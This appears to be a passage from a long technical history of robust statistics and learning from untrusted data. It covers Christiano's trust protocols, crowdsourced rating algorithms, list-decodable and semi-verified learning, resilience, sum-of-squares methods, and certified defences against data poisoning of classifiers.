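The general theorem covers any series of proposed interactions with payoffs between −ρ and ρ, as long as the two partners' payoffs are equal on average or the partners can compensate each other. It compares an honest group's total payoff after T rounds with what the group would have earned if its members had interacted only with each other. The shortfall is at most of order ρ(NT²)^(1/3). Christiano also proves that no protocol can always keep the shortfall below the order of ρ√(NT), because the honest users must use some interactions to find out who is dishonest.

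This guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so it protects against ordinary disagreement as well as malice. For example, two groups of film lovers with opposite tastes can both follow the protocol, and each will do nearly as well as if it had ignored the other's recommendations.

To achieve this, a central program keeps a table of the probabilities that it will let each pair of users interact. Every probability starts at 1, so at first everyone trusts everyone. After each round, a learning algorithm slightly lowers some probabilities with "cut" adjustments and slightly raises others with "join" adjustments.

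The proof is by contradiction. If some honest group ended up far below its benchmark, then a single fixed adjustment, joining all pairs inside the group and cutting all pairs between members and outsiders, would have raised the payoffs substantially. But the learning algorithm always does almost as well as the best fixed adjustment, and its own adjustments change the table only slowly, so no improvement that large can remain. The program does not need to identify the honest group, because the argument applies to every possible group.

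A favour leaves one user worse off and another better off, so the protocol also records debts in a digital currency. Christiano found that manipulators could break many simpler currency systems by hoarding money, which left honest users without enough to trade with each other. In his version, a unit of currency counts for more as a user's balance falls, so no one runs out completely.

Christiano lists several limitations. The program is centralised, an honest user might gain by departing from the protocol, and the system only accepts or rejects proposed interactions, so it cannot pick the best of a hundred merchants. He presents the work as a contribution to trust on the internet and doesn't mention risks from AI. He claims that its guarantee against general attacks is new, and that earlier work assumed narrower threat models.

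### Sharing advice with dishonest users

Christiano's *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, the second paper, is dated 11 April 2016, the same month the two groups posted their robust mean estimators. It starts from a classic problem in learning theory. A user repeatedly chooses which of M experts to follow, and after each choice sees how well every expert would have done. The user's regret is their actual loss minus the loss from following the single best expert throughout.

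In Christiano's version, many users face this problem and can post their results on a public bulletin board, where dishonest users may post anything. If the honest users knew each other, they could pool their results and learn much faster than anyone could alone. But if they pool everyone's results, even a small share of manipulators can mislead the standard algorithms.

Suppose there are a million experts and 10,000 users, a third of the users are honest, and each user makes 100 decisions. Ignoring constants, an honest user who learns alone has a regret of √(k log M), or about 37, where k is the number of decisions and M is the number of experts. If the honest users knew each other, the regret would be about 0.6. Christiano's algorithm isn't told who is honest, and its regret is about √(k log(1/α)), or 10, where α is the fraction of users who are honest. Almost all of this regret comes from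 learning whom to trust. Some of it is unavoidable, because if the community consists of 1/α groups with different tastes, every user has to find out which group they belong to.

Christiano has the algorithm learn, for each expert, which users should receive that expert's advice. If the honest users were doing much worse than their best expert, advising exactly those users would raise that expert's weight, so the algorithm would learn to do it. A more obvious solution would create a separate copy of each expert to advise every possible set of users, one of which would be exactly the honest users. This is impractical because 100 users form more than 10³⁰ sets.

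The algorithm is efficient by theoretical standards, but it stores a number for every combination of user and expert, or ten billion numbers in this example. Christiano's motivating examples are again commercial: product recommendations, and search engines whose "users" may be trying to promote their clients' pages.

### Raters, a manager and a low-rank matrix

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (June 2016), Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar considered a manager who wants to pick out the best items in a large collection, such as student essays in an online course. Each of n raters scores some randomly chosen items between 0 and 1. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning their scores match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The manager also scores a few items.

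The goal is to find the best fraction β of the items. The algorithm succeeds if the average quality of its selection is at most ε below that of the true best items. (In this paper ε is therefore a tolerance for lost quality. The contamination fraction is 1 − α.)

A common way to check raters is to mix in questions with known answers. Steinhardt and his co-authors thought this too restrictive, because tasks such as translating a paragraph have many good answers, and students who grade each other may collude. They looked for agreement among raters instead. If a fraction α of the raters are reliable, they should form a large cluster with similar opinions. At most 1/α separate clusters of that size can exist, so the manager could check each one.

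But each rater sees only a tiny share of a large collection, so two raters almost never score the same item and can rarely be compared directly. The algorithm must therefore use all the ratings together. It arranges them in a matrix with a row for each rater and a column for each item, with zeros where there is no rating. It then looks for a second matrix, M, whose rows mark the items each rater would put in the top fraction β.

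If M were exactly right, the rows of all the reliable raters would be identical. That part of the matrix would have rank 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of one pattern. The algorithm therefore chooses the M that agrees best with the observed ratings, subject to three constraints:

- Each entry lies between 0 and 1.
- The entries in a row add up to at most β times the number of items.
- The nuclear norm of M, which is the sum of its singular values, stays below a fixed limit.

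Limiting the matrix's nuclear norm instead of its rank makes the problem convex, so it can be solved in polynomial time. The limit removes noise because random errors in individual ratings follow no common pattern, and a matrix with few patterns cannot reproduce them.

The constraint on rows blocks an attack in which a spammer gives the top score to a random half of the items and the bottom score to the rest. Without the constraint, this spammer would have more influence than an honest rater who gives high scores to only a tenth of the items.

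Adversaries can still affect the honest rows through the limit on the nuclear norm, which all rows share. The limit cannot be too strict, because the adversaries may produce several patterns as complex as the honest one, and M needs room for all of them. The main new step in the proof shows that the adversaries' influence on the honest rows stays small.

In the final step, the algorithm scores each row of M by how highly the manager rated the items marked in it. It then averages the αn highest-scoring rows and converts the average into a definite selection of items. Some of those rows may belong to dishonest raters, but this does no harm, because a row is included only if the manager also rated its marked items highly.

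### Why the manager has to rate anything

When fewer than half the raters are reliable, no algorithm can succeed from the ratings alone. Suppose a third are reliable. The adversaries can form two groups of the same size that behave like the reliable one, but with the names of the items shuffled. All three groups are then equally consistent and equally noisy, so an algorithm can't tell from the ratings which group is telling the truth.

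A few ratings by the manager break the symmetry. To judge a candidate selection to within ε, the manager must rate about 1/ε² items in it. Only a fraction β of randomly chosen items fall in the selection, so the manager must rate about 1/(βε²) items in total. Steinhardt and his co-authors show that no method can succeed with substantially fewer ratings if α is at most β. The same three authors soon generalized this combination of a few trusted observations and many untrusted ones into a model called semi-verified learning.

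### What the bounds mean in numbers

The theorem requires about 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each rater when there are as many items as raters. Suppose a third of the raters are reliable and the manager wants the top tenth of the items with a quality loss of at most 0.1. Then α is 1/3 and both β and ε are 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each rater has to provide

27 × 10 × 10,000 = 2.7 million ratings,

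and the manager 10 × 100 = 1,000. Neither number grows with the number of raters. (The abstract that Steinhardt and colleagues published in the conference proceedings has α where the theorem has α³, which would lower the first figure to 300,000.)

At ten seconds per rating, the manager would finish in under three hours, but each rater would need almost four years of full-time work to rate 2.7 million items. The collection would have to contain at least that many items, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this accuracy for a class of 500 students who grade each other's essays.

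Dishonest raters contribute only a factor of 27 to the 2.7 million, and the formula would still give 100,000 if every rater were reliable. The largest factor, 10,000, comes from ε⁴. Steinhardt and his co-authors thought the bound was probably not the best possible and hoped for one closer to log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²), which would be about 1,100 ratings here. The problem may therefore require far fewer ratings than their proof does.

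The theorem shows that, in principle, the work per person need not grow with the size of the crowd, even if most of the crowd is malicious. That was not obvious beforehand. But the theorem doesn't provide a procedure that a teacher or a company could run with a guarantee. Because the paper has no experiments, it is also unclear how many ratings the algorithm would need against realistic dishonest raters. The filter had a similar gap between proof and practical use until its authors loosened the thresholds by trial and error.

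The result also depends on assumptions about the reliable raters, who may be harsher or more lenient than the manager but must rank the items in roughly the same order. If quality is either good or bad and each honest rating has only a three-in-five chance of matching the manager's, the error bound triples. Because of the ε⁴ term, restoring the original accuracy takes 81 times as many ratings.

It is harder to rely on honest raters making independent errors. If they all miss the same well-disguised flaw, adding more of them will not reveal it. The theorem does not cover this case, because its adversary controls the dishonest raters but cannot mislead the honest ones. This is a serious limitation for Steinhardt's original purpose, since people who give feedback to an AI system may well share blind spots.

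### How far the overlap went

Steinhardt and his co-authors call Christiano's two papers the work closest to their own, but note two differences. Christiano's users find out how good an item was after they have dealt with it, and his algorithms never have to produce one overall list of the best items. The authors thought there might be theoretical ties between the two settings but did not work any out, so their paper resembles Christiano's in its problem more than it borrows his methods.

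According to *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016), Steinhardt, Christiano and three others founded a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers in 2012, which later included classes on AI safety. In the same month as the crowdsourcing paper, the two co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which proposed five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, where he applied worst-case reasoning to alignment.

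Some funding also came from people concerned about AI. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Steinhardt acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, along with fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and the US National Science Foundation. The institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, describes a plan to give 37 teams about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker.

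The acknowledgment does not specify which grant. The $88,050 grant in Steinhardt's own name was for the summer programme. A likelier source is the $255,160 grant for his doctoral adviser, Percy Liang, described in *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016). Liang's project was about guarantees for machine learning, including models that work on every data distribution within a "safe" family. In an interview on the same page, Liang says that average accuracy "is not a good interface for AI safety", and asks what anyone should do with a system that is 80 percent reliable. Open Philanthropy later funded Liang's group as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

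Steinhardt's co-authors acknowledge no such support. Charikar thanks the National Science Foundation and the Simons programme for established researchers, and Valiant thanks the National Science Foundation, the Sloan Foundation and the Okawa Foundation. Charikar and colleagues give three reasons for their joint paper:

- It is natural to ask what anyone can learn when most of the data are bad.
- People who collect data often have to choose between a small reliable dataset and a large doubtful one.
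- The results help to separate mixtures of distributions.

They also mention secure learning systems, but not risks from advanced AI. Even on his Stanford web page, Steinhardt listed provable security against all attacks within a threat model first among his research directions and mentioned the long-term impacts of AI separately.

The two groups behind the April 2016 algorithms said they developed them because real data is messy. Both published before the crowdsourcing paper appeared, and Charikar and colleagues cite both groups' work as the closest to their own. Steinhardt told Imbue that people at several universities were thinking about these questions at about the same time.

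Concern about AI therefore helps explain why Steinhardt entered the field, and perhaps why he began with cases where most of the data come from dishonest people. The revival of robust statistics was already under way without him, so this concern doesn't explain it. The two lines of work met later, when Steinhardt and five of the six people who wrote the filter paper developed *Sever*, a robust method for training models.

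## Learning when most of the data is untrusted

The 2016 algorithms work only if most of the data are good, and the crowdsourcing algorithm tolerates a dishonest majority only in ratings. Charikar and colleagues extended that tolerance to many problems of fitting a model by minimising an average loss, such as estimating a mean or a probability distribution. Their guarantees depend on α, the fraction of good data, which may be far below one half. The other points can be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary who has seen the good ones.

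### Why no single answer is possible

Suppose that, of 3,000 points in a plane, 1,000 are a genuine sample from a normal distribution. An adversary draws two more samples of 1,000 from the same distribution and shifts each one, so that the data form three clusters with centres 50 apart. As with the three groups of raters in the crowdsourcing problem, the data give no way to tell which cluster is genuine. A single estimate of the genuine centre can be less than 25 away from at most one of the three centres. If each cluster is equally likely to be genuine, the estimate is off by 25 or more with probability at least 2/3. More data would not help, and the adversary can increase the error without limit by moving the clusters further apart.

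Charikar and colleagues use the same argument with two clusters to show that a single answer is impossible even when α is exactly one half.

However, a fake cluster needs about as many points as the genuine one to be equally plausible, so the adversary has room for only nine fakes when α = 0.1. Bad points close to the good ones can bias an estimate only slightly, and those far away form clusters of their own. Charikar and colleagues therefore hoped that ambiguity between clusters was the only serious obstacle.

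### Lists of answers and verified points

They proposed two ways around it. The first is list-decodable learning, in which the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. Formally, a problem is (m, η) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which has an error of at most η. Without a limit on m, the algorithm could return a fine grid over all possible answers, which would always contain a good one. A list of three is enough for the three clusters, but nine fakes require a list of at least ten.

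Steinhardt had started out looking for an error-correcting code for human feedback, and the idea of a list also comes from coding theory. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Peter Elias and John Wozencraft, who in the late 1950s considered messages too garbled to have a single reading. Their decoder returns every message the sender could have sent. Balcan, Blum and Vempala brought lists into learning theory in 2008, with an algorithm that returns several ways of clustering a dataset, one of them good. The algorithm tolerated only a small share of adversarial points, about 1/k for k clusters, and its list could grow exponentially with the dimension. For three clusters in 100 dimensions, the formula for the list's length gives about 10¹⁴³ candidates, ignoring constants.

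The other proposal is semi-verified learning, in which the algorithm also receives k points that someone has verified as coming from the distribution of interest. In the example, one such point would almost certainly fall near the genuine cluster and so identify it. Charikar and colleagues were thinking of crowdsourced data and unreliable sensors, where checking every record is too expensive but checking a few is easy.

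An algorithm for either model yields one for the other. Given a list of m candidates, one can compare any two by projecting the verified points onto the line through them and choosing the candidate nearer to the average of the projections. The chance of choosing the wrong one falls exponentially with the number of verified points, so about log m points are enough to choose from the whole list.

In the opposite direction, an algorithm that needs k verified points can be used when none are available. One can pick k untrusted points at random and treat them as verified. All of them are good with probability about α^k, so at least one of (1/α)^k attempts will probably succeed. The answers from all the attempts form the list, which is short only if k is small. With α = 0.1 and k = 3, a thousand attempts include an all-good one about 63% of the time.

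### How the 2017 algorithm works

Each data point i has a convex loss function fᵢ(w), which measures how badly a parameter w fits that point. In mean estimation, fᵢ(w) is the squared distance from w to the point. The usual method chooses a single w that minimises the total loss, but one bad point can move w arbitrarily far. Charikar and colleagues give every point its own parameter wᵢ, so that a bad point has no direct effect on the parameters of good ones.

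With nothing to connect them, each wᵢ would simply settle on its own data point. The algorithm therefore keeps all the parameters inside one shared ellipse and adds a penalty for the ellipse's size. It minimises

Σ cᵢfᵢ(wᵢ) + λ tr(Y),

where Y is the matrix that defines the ellipse, tr(Y) is the sum of its squared half-axes, λ sets the strength of the penalty and the weights cᵢ all start at 1. This is a convex problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

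The penalty is small for an ellipse that is long in a few directions but very large for one that is wide in all of them. Suppose the data form ten clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and centres 100 from the origin. An ellipse with a trace of 10 × 100² = 100,000 can contain all ten centres. But each point also lies about 100 from the centre of its cluster, in a random direction. An ellipse that let every parameter match its own point would have to be nearly a ball of radius 100, with a trace of 10,000 × 100² = 100 million. The penalty therefore pulls the parameters of the good points towards the centre of their cluster, which removes most of the noise. The limit on the nuclear norm had the same purpose in the rating algorithm, but the ellipse is stricter because its trace limits the nuclear norm of every subset of the parameters at once.

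An adversary can still distort the ellipse, for example with a loss function so steep that the ellipse has to stretch to a distant target. To detect such points, the algorithm takes each point i and finds the average of at least αn/2 of the current parameters that fits it best. If point i is good, many others resemble it, and some average will fit it almost as well as its own wᵢ does. If every average fits much worse, the algorithm lowers the weight cᵢ in proportion to the gap. It then solves the problem again, and repeats the process until the trace is at most 6r²/α, where r is a known bound on the length of the true parameter.

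The proof uses much the same counting argument as the proof for the filter. As long as the ellipse is too large, the good points lose weight at most half as fast as the average point, so they end with at least half of their original weight. Every round reduces at least one point's weight to zero, so the algorithm stops after at most n rounds.

The final ellipse contains an accurate parameter. For a mean, the squared distance between this parameter and the truth is at most of order σr/√α, where σ² bounds the variance of the good data in every direction. With σ = 1, α = 0.1 and r = 1,000, the bound on the distance is about 56. This is a modest improvement on picking a good data point at random, which would be about 100 from the true mean in 10,000 dimensions.

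The error shrinks with r, so the algorithm groups the parameters into clusters and runs the same procedure inside each cluster with a smaller r. Each pass halves the distance from the truth until it is a small multiple of the final error. This takes seven or eight passes if the distance starts at 1,000.

The grouping must keep the good points together even if the adversary scatters points between the clusters to blur their boundaries. The algorithm uses padded decompositions, which are random partitions into groups of limited diameter that leave any given neighbourhood in one piece with probability 7/8. It generates many partitions and gives each point a parameter close to the ones it gets from at least half of them. With high probability, at least three quarters of the partitions keep the good points together, so any half includes some that do. Finally, the algorithm keeps only clusters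 with at least close to αn points. These clusters do not overlap, so there are at most about 1/α of them.

### What the guarantee is worth

For the mean, the theorem assumes only that the good data have variance at most σ² in every direction and that there are at least d/α points in total. The algorithm then returns O(1/α) candidates, one of which is within a constant times

σ√(log(2/α)/α)

of the true mean. For α = 0.1 and σ = 1 this is about 5.5 before constants, in any number of dimensions, while a typical good point in 10,000 dimensions lies about 100 from the mean.

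Averaging only verified points would require about 330 of them to reach an error of 5.5. With the list, a handful of verified points is enough to pick a good candidate. However, the constants in the proof are not small (the first stage alone has a factor of 18), and Charikar and colleagues ran no experiments.

Bounded variance is a weak assumption, and a sample from such a distribution can still contain a few extreme points that greatly inflate the sample's variance. Charikar and colleagues prove that at least half of the sample has variance at most 24σ² in every direction, provided there are at least as many points as dimensions. They count the rest as additional outliers. As a result, their bound for α = 3/4 improves on those in both 2016 papers, which assumed more about the inliers. The 2016 methods are better when nearly all the data are good, because their error falls towards zero as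 the contamination fraction does.

The clustering stage works only for loss functions that curve upward everywhere at least as fast as some fixed quadratic. Without that property, the algorithm returns only the ellipse, though very little verified data may then be needed to choose a parameter from it. For exponential families, a common class of probability models, a single verified point is enough. The point's noise is spread over all d directions, and the ellipse is thin in most of them, so the noise has little effect on the choice.

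The theorem guarantees almost nothing for linear classification. Its bound on the excess loss is of order 1/√α, or about 3 for α = 0.1, while a classifier that always assigns both labels equal probability has a loss of 0.69.

Theorists had reason to value these results even without an adversary, because the results also apply to the old problem of separating a mixture of k distributions. One can treat each component in turn as the good data and all the others as outliers. If every component contributes an equal share, α is 1/k, and the new algorithm separates components whose centres are about σ√k apart, up to a logarithmic factor. The best efficient methods for clean mixtures needed the same separation, even though they relied on every component being well behaved. Charikar and colleagues found it surprising that treating the other components as arbitrary outliers barely weakened the guarantee.

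The results for networks were similar. Suppose k communities of equal size are hidden in a network, and members are twice as likely to link to each other as to outsiders. The algorithm approximately recovers the communities if each member has somewhat more than k³ links, even when some other members link arbitrarily. The best efficient methods for clean data needed about k² links per member.

### Resilience

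These proofs are long, in large part because the algorithm must be fast. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) separated the question of whether corrupted data contain enough information from whether a computer can extract it quickly. A set of points is resilient with radius τ if, after deleting any subset up to a stated share, the mean of the remaining points is within τ of a fixed centre.

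Suppose that 1,000 points include a set S of 900 good ones, and that S is resilient with radius τ when it loses up to one ninth of its points. An estimator can search for any set S′ of 900 points with the same property. Each set leaves out 100 points, so the two share at least 800, which is eight ninths of each. The mean of the shared points is therefore within τ of both centres. This puts the centres at most 2τ apart, so the centre of S′ is a good estimate of the centre of S. The same argument works for any contamination fraction ε below one half if S is resilient to losing a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of its points.

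The set S′ may contain up to 100 outliers. The argument does not require identifying them, because outliers in a large resilient set cannot move its mean far.

Deleting points shifts the mean most when those points are the most extreme in some direction, so resilience amounts to having thin tails in every direction. If the variance is at most σ², deleting a share ε of the points moves the mean by at most about σ√ε. If the p-th moments are bounded, the shift is at most of order ε^(1−1/p). For data with bounded moments, these limits gave new bounds on the error achievable with unlimited computing time.

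A similar argument works when the good points are a minority. It starts from a maximal collection of disjoint resilient sets, each containing at least a share α/2 of the data. There are at most 2/α such sets, and the good set must overlap at least one of them substantially, since otherwise its leftover points would form another resilient set. The list of the sets' centres therefore has at least one accurate entry. The overlap may be only a small part of the good set, but its mean still cannot be very far from the good set's mean. If deleting a share η of the points moves the mean of the rest by at most τ, the deleted points have a mean within τ(1 − η)/η of the original mean, because the weighted deviations of the two parts from that mean cancel.

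This shows that the data contain enough information for an estimate, but not that the estimate can be computed efficiently. In the example with 1,000 points, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 900 of them, and the general search takes exponential time. The efficient algorithms look instead for bounded variance, which a computer can check by finding one eigenvalue.

Steinhardt and colleagues also showed that any set resilient to losing half its points contains a core, at least half its size, whose variance in every direction is at most a constant times τ². They found it striking that the constant does not depend on the dimension.

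An algorithm that relies only on variance still has an error of σ√ε even when the tails are thin enough to allow a much smaller one. In the network problem, the resilience argument needs a number of links proportional to 1/α², ignoring logarithmic factors, while the efficient algorithm needs a number proportional to 1/α³, which is ten times as many when each community holds a tenth of the members.

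### Sum-of-squares methods and regression

Researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy with sum-of-squares methods, which can use more of the data's structure than its variance. These methods describe the unknown good set with polynomial equations. For instance, let sᵢ equal 1 if point i belongs to the set and 0 otherwise, so that sᵢ² = sᵢ. Solving such systems exactly is hard in general, so the methods instead solve a convex program for a table of numbers that behave like averages of products of the variables over possible solutions. The table must satisfy the equations and give every squared polynomial, up to some degree, an average of at least zero.

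There may be no actual solution with these averages. But the table still satisfies any inequality that can be proved by adding up squares of limited degree, the way x² + y² ≥ 2xy can be proved from (x − y)² ≥ 0. If a researcher can prove in this restricted form that two candidate sets have similar means, the conclusion also holds for the table, and the researcher can read an estimate from the table. This turns a proof that the data contain enough information into an algorithm for computing the estimate.

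The tables become very large as the degree rises. With 1,000 variables and polynomials of degree 8, the program uses a matrix with about 42 billion rows. The results are therefore mostly of theoretical interest, even though the running time is polynomial for any fixed degree.

Two groups independently applied the method to list-decodable regression. In *List-Decodable Linear Regression*, Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) studied records that each have a vector of predictors x and an outcome y. In a share α of the records, y is the inner product of x with a hidden vector, plus a little noise. The other records are arbitrary. Their algorithm returns O(1/α) vectors, one of which is close to the hidden vector. Raghavendra and Yau (2019) obtained a similar result in *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares*.

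Regression requires the good data to have anti-concentrated predictors as well as bounded variance, meaning that only a small share of the predictors may lie close to any one hyperplane. Karmalkar and colleagues prove that no method can succeed without such an assumption, even with unlimited running time. Suppose, for example, that every predictor is a string of d random bits and y is another random bit, independent of them. For each position in the string, y equals the bit there in about half of the records, and within that half the strings still look completely random. The data therefore fit d different explanations equally well, each with α = 1/2, and no list shorter than d can cover them. This can't happen when the predictors are normally distributed.

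For such predictors, the running time is (d/α) raised to a power of order 1/α⁸. At α = 1/3, that power is 6,561, ignoring constant factors. *List-Decodable Covariance Estimation* (2022) gives the best earlier exponent as 1/(ηα)⁴, where η is the target error, and notes that a later technique lowered it to log(1/η)/α⁴. For α = 1/3 and η = 0.1, these exponents are 810,000 and about 190. The same paper presents the first algorithm that recovers the hidden vector exactly, without knowing how the predictors vary or how long the vector is. The algorithm returns a longer list, but the list's length depends only on α.

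Some of these problems may unavoidably require a lot of computation. A list-decodable algorithm also learns mixtures, since each component can be treated as the good data, and Charikar and colleagues point out that researchers believe some mixtures are computationally hard to learn. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) studies the limits of fast algorithms for regression in the simplest case, where the predictors are standard normal. It uses the same statistical-query model as the earlier lower bounds for mean estimation.

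### Learning with a few trusted points

Work on semi-verified learning examined how small α can be when some trusted data are available. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider n items that are each good or bad. Every reviewer rates r randomly chosen items, a share α of the reviewers are reliable and make independent errors at rate p, and the learner is told the true value of a fixed number of items. Nearly all the other values can then be recovered if

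α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

With ten ratings per reviewer and no errors, slightly more than one reliable reviewer in 1,024 is enough. At an error rate of 10%, the threshold rises to about one in 357.

The threshold comes from counting patterns. Ten items have 1,024 possible patterns of ratings. Above the threshold, the correct pattern makes up more than 1/1,024 of the reviews of those ten items, whatever the unreliable reviewers do. Not all 1,024 patterns can be that common, so at least one is too rare to be correct, and the learner can rule it out. Ruling out one pattern for every set of ten items leaves a limited number of substantially different assignments of values, and the learner uses the known items to choose among them. At the threshold, the unreliable reviewers can make all 1,024 patterns equally common, so the dataset contains no information about which one is correct.

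The method needs many reviews of every set of r items, so with n items it requires more than n^r reviewers. For 1,000 items and three ratings per reviewer, that is more than a billion people. The bound for the 2016 rating algorithm instead required millions of ratings from each rater.

Meister and Valiant apply the adversarial model to data from people who aren't adversaries. In their main example, a company has a large survey of its customers and wants to know what students like. If it recruits a few students to rate some of the products, it can treat the customers who aren't students as outliers and recover the students' preferences for nearly every product. The filter discarded a small population as noise in the 2017 genetic data, but here the small population is the good data, and the recruited students' ratings are the trusted points that identify it.

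Zeng and Shen (2021) study how to learn a classifier from crowd workers' labels in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*. A majority vote can be wrong even without malice. They mention an experiment in which more than 60% of respondents confidently but wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In their model, a share α of the workers are mostly reliable and the rest may collude. The learner gives each example to several workers and can send a few examples to a trusted expert.

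If a fifth of the workers are reliable, and each reliable worker is wrong at most 1% of the time on any example, then at least 19.8% of the workforce gives the right label. Any label chosen by more than 80.2% of workers must therefore be correct. When the majority is smaller, the learner asks the expert and removes the workers who were wrong, so dishonest workers can stay only by labeling these examples correctly. The number of expert answers and the number of labels per example depend on α but not on the size of the dataset.

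This guarantee assumes nothing about the distribution of the examples, but it requires that reliable workers be wrong on any example with probability at most α/16, which is 1.25% when α is 0.2. A question that misleads even a few percent of the reliable workers breaks this condition. In the other semi-verified results, the trusted points must also be a fair sample of the good data. Those theorems do not apply if someone verifies only the records that are easy to check.

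### Higher accuracy from longer lists

For normally distributed data, later algorithms reduced the error in estimating the mean from about √(log(2/α)/α) to about √log(1/α), or from 5.5 to 1.5 when α is 0.1, ignoring constants. No method can do better with a list whose length is polynomial in 1/α. Chen, Compton and colleagues showed how much longer the list must be to reduce the error further in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025).

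Earlier proofs, like the one based on resilience, work by finding a set that shares some of its points with the good data. If the shared part is a tenth of the good points, it could be the most extreme tenth in some direction. For a standard normal distribution, the mean of that tenth is 1.75 from the true mean, so such an argument cannot give an error close to zero.

Chen and colleagues count the possible means directly. A point is a candidate for the mean if the density of the data is everywhere at least α times that of a standard normal distribution centred on that point. Suppose the candidates are at least 10√log(1/α) apart, and each location belongs to the region of its nearest candidate. At least half of each candidate's distribution then lies in its own region, so every region contains at least α/2 of the data. Because the regions do not overlap, there can be at most 2/α candidates.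 When candidates are closer together, each region holds less than half of its candidate's distribution, but the proof uses a geometric inequality to show that it still holds enough to bound the number of candidates.

For an error of η, the necessary and sufficient length of the list is

exp(c log²(1/α)/η²),

where the constant c differs between the upper and lower bounds. The length does not depend on the dimension. If α is 0.25 and c is 1, a list of about 2,200 candidates reaches an error of 0.5, while an error of 0.01 would take a list of about 10^8,300.

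Their algorithm uses a filter based on high-degree polynomials to find a low-dimensional subspace close to all the possible means, then searches within that subspace. It does not use sum-of-squares methods. For fixed α and η, it runs in time polynomial in the dimension, but the number of samples contains a term that is exponential in the length of the list. Even for the list of 2,200, that term is around 10^950.

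The list also reduces how much trusted data is needed. About log²(1/α)/η⁴ trusted points are enough to choose from it, compared with d/η² for simply averaging trusted points. In 10,000 dimensions, with α = 0.25 and η = 0.5, that is about 31 points instead of 40,000, again ignoring constants. With the same α but an error of η = 0.01, the list would help only above about 19,000 dimensions.

All of this depends on knowing that the good data are exactly normal with variance 1 in every direction. Suppose α is 0.1 and the whole dataset looks like a standard normal cloud around the origin. If the good points have variance exactly 1, their mean must be at the origin, because a cloud centred anywhere else would need more points far out on one side than the dataset contains.

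If the variance is only known to be at most 1, the good tenth could be centred up to 1.27 from the origin in any direction, with a variance of about 0.3 along that direction. Charikar and colleagues had used this construction to prove a lower bound. In 10,000 dimensions, even with unlimited untrusted data, any list of up to 2^9,999 candidates has at least a 50% chance of containing none within 0.32 of the true mean. Reaching that accuracy by adding verified data would take at least 3,000 points.

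## From theorems to data poisoning in practice

The theorems on untrusted data describe how error grows with the share of bad points, usually up to an unknown constant. Someone who runs a spam filter needs to know something more specific, such as how many messages it will misclassify if a spammer controls 3% of its training data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang tried to compute such answers for particular datasets in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). They noted that the 2016 algorithms and their successors had good asymptotic guarantees but gave no useful error figures for a concrete dataset and defence. Grants from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the work, but its stated subject is ordinary computer security, where an attacker may need only a user account to add false data to a training set.

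### Bounding every attack on a dataset

Their model is a game between an attacker and a defender. It starts with n clean training points drawn at random. The attacker sees them all, knows the defender's algorithm and adds εn poisoned points. The defender then trains a classifier on the combined data, aiming for low average loss on new, clean data. ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean points, so 30% poison makes up about 23% of the combined set. Unlike the adversary in the strong contamination model, this attacker cannot delete clean points.

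The defender removes outliers before training. One rule discards points too far from the centre of their class, and another does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. Together the rules define a permitted region, and poisoned points outside it have no effect on training.

Testing such a defence against known attacks cannot rule out a cleverer one, so Steinhardt and his co-authors looked for a bound on all attacks at once. For any fixed classifier, the attacker can do the most harm by putting every poisoned point at the one permitted location where the classifier's loss is largest. The total loss is then at most

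(average loss on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss in the permitted region).

The defender trains by minimising the total loss, so the trained classifier's total loss cannot exceed the ceiling computed from any fixed classifier. Its loss on the clean data cannot exceed its total loss, so each such ceiling is also an upper bound on the clean loss. The problem is to find a fixed classifier whose ceiling is low.

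The search alternates between two steps: it finds the worst permitted point for the current classifier, then adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss there. The lowest ceiling found during the search is the upper bound. The worst points also form a candidate attack, and training on them shows how much damage an attacker can do. If the loss is convex and the poison cannot affect the permitted region, the gap between the bound and the attack shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows. A small gap shows that the bound is only slightly pessimistic and that no attack can do much more damage than the candidate.

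The bound is approximate because it assumes that training loss is close to test loss and that removing some clean points as outliers hardly changes the classifier. Computing it also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommended it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

They first tested an oracle defence, which knows the true class centres. On MNIST-1-7, a set of 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, even with 30% poison, and the certified bound was 7%. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, the error also stayed at or below 4%, with a bound of 10%.

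IMDB film reviews were much easier to attack. Poisoning 3% of the data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the poison had to get past the same kind of oracle. The classifier represents each review by which of 89,527 words it contains, and most of those words have little to do with whether the review is favourable. These words enlarge the permitted region without moving the two classes further apart.

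A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that include the poison. On MNIST-1-7 this made little difference when the poison was 5% or less, but 30% poison raised the error from 1% to 40%, close to the 50% of random guessing. On Dogfish the error reached 22%. The poison had shifted the estimated centres, which tilted the permitted region until it included points far outside the clean data. Steinhardt and his co-authors concluded that outlier removal must itself withstand attack. The filter had been designed to do so when estimating a mean.

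### Five defences that failed

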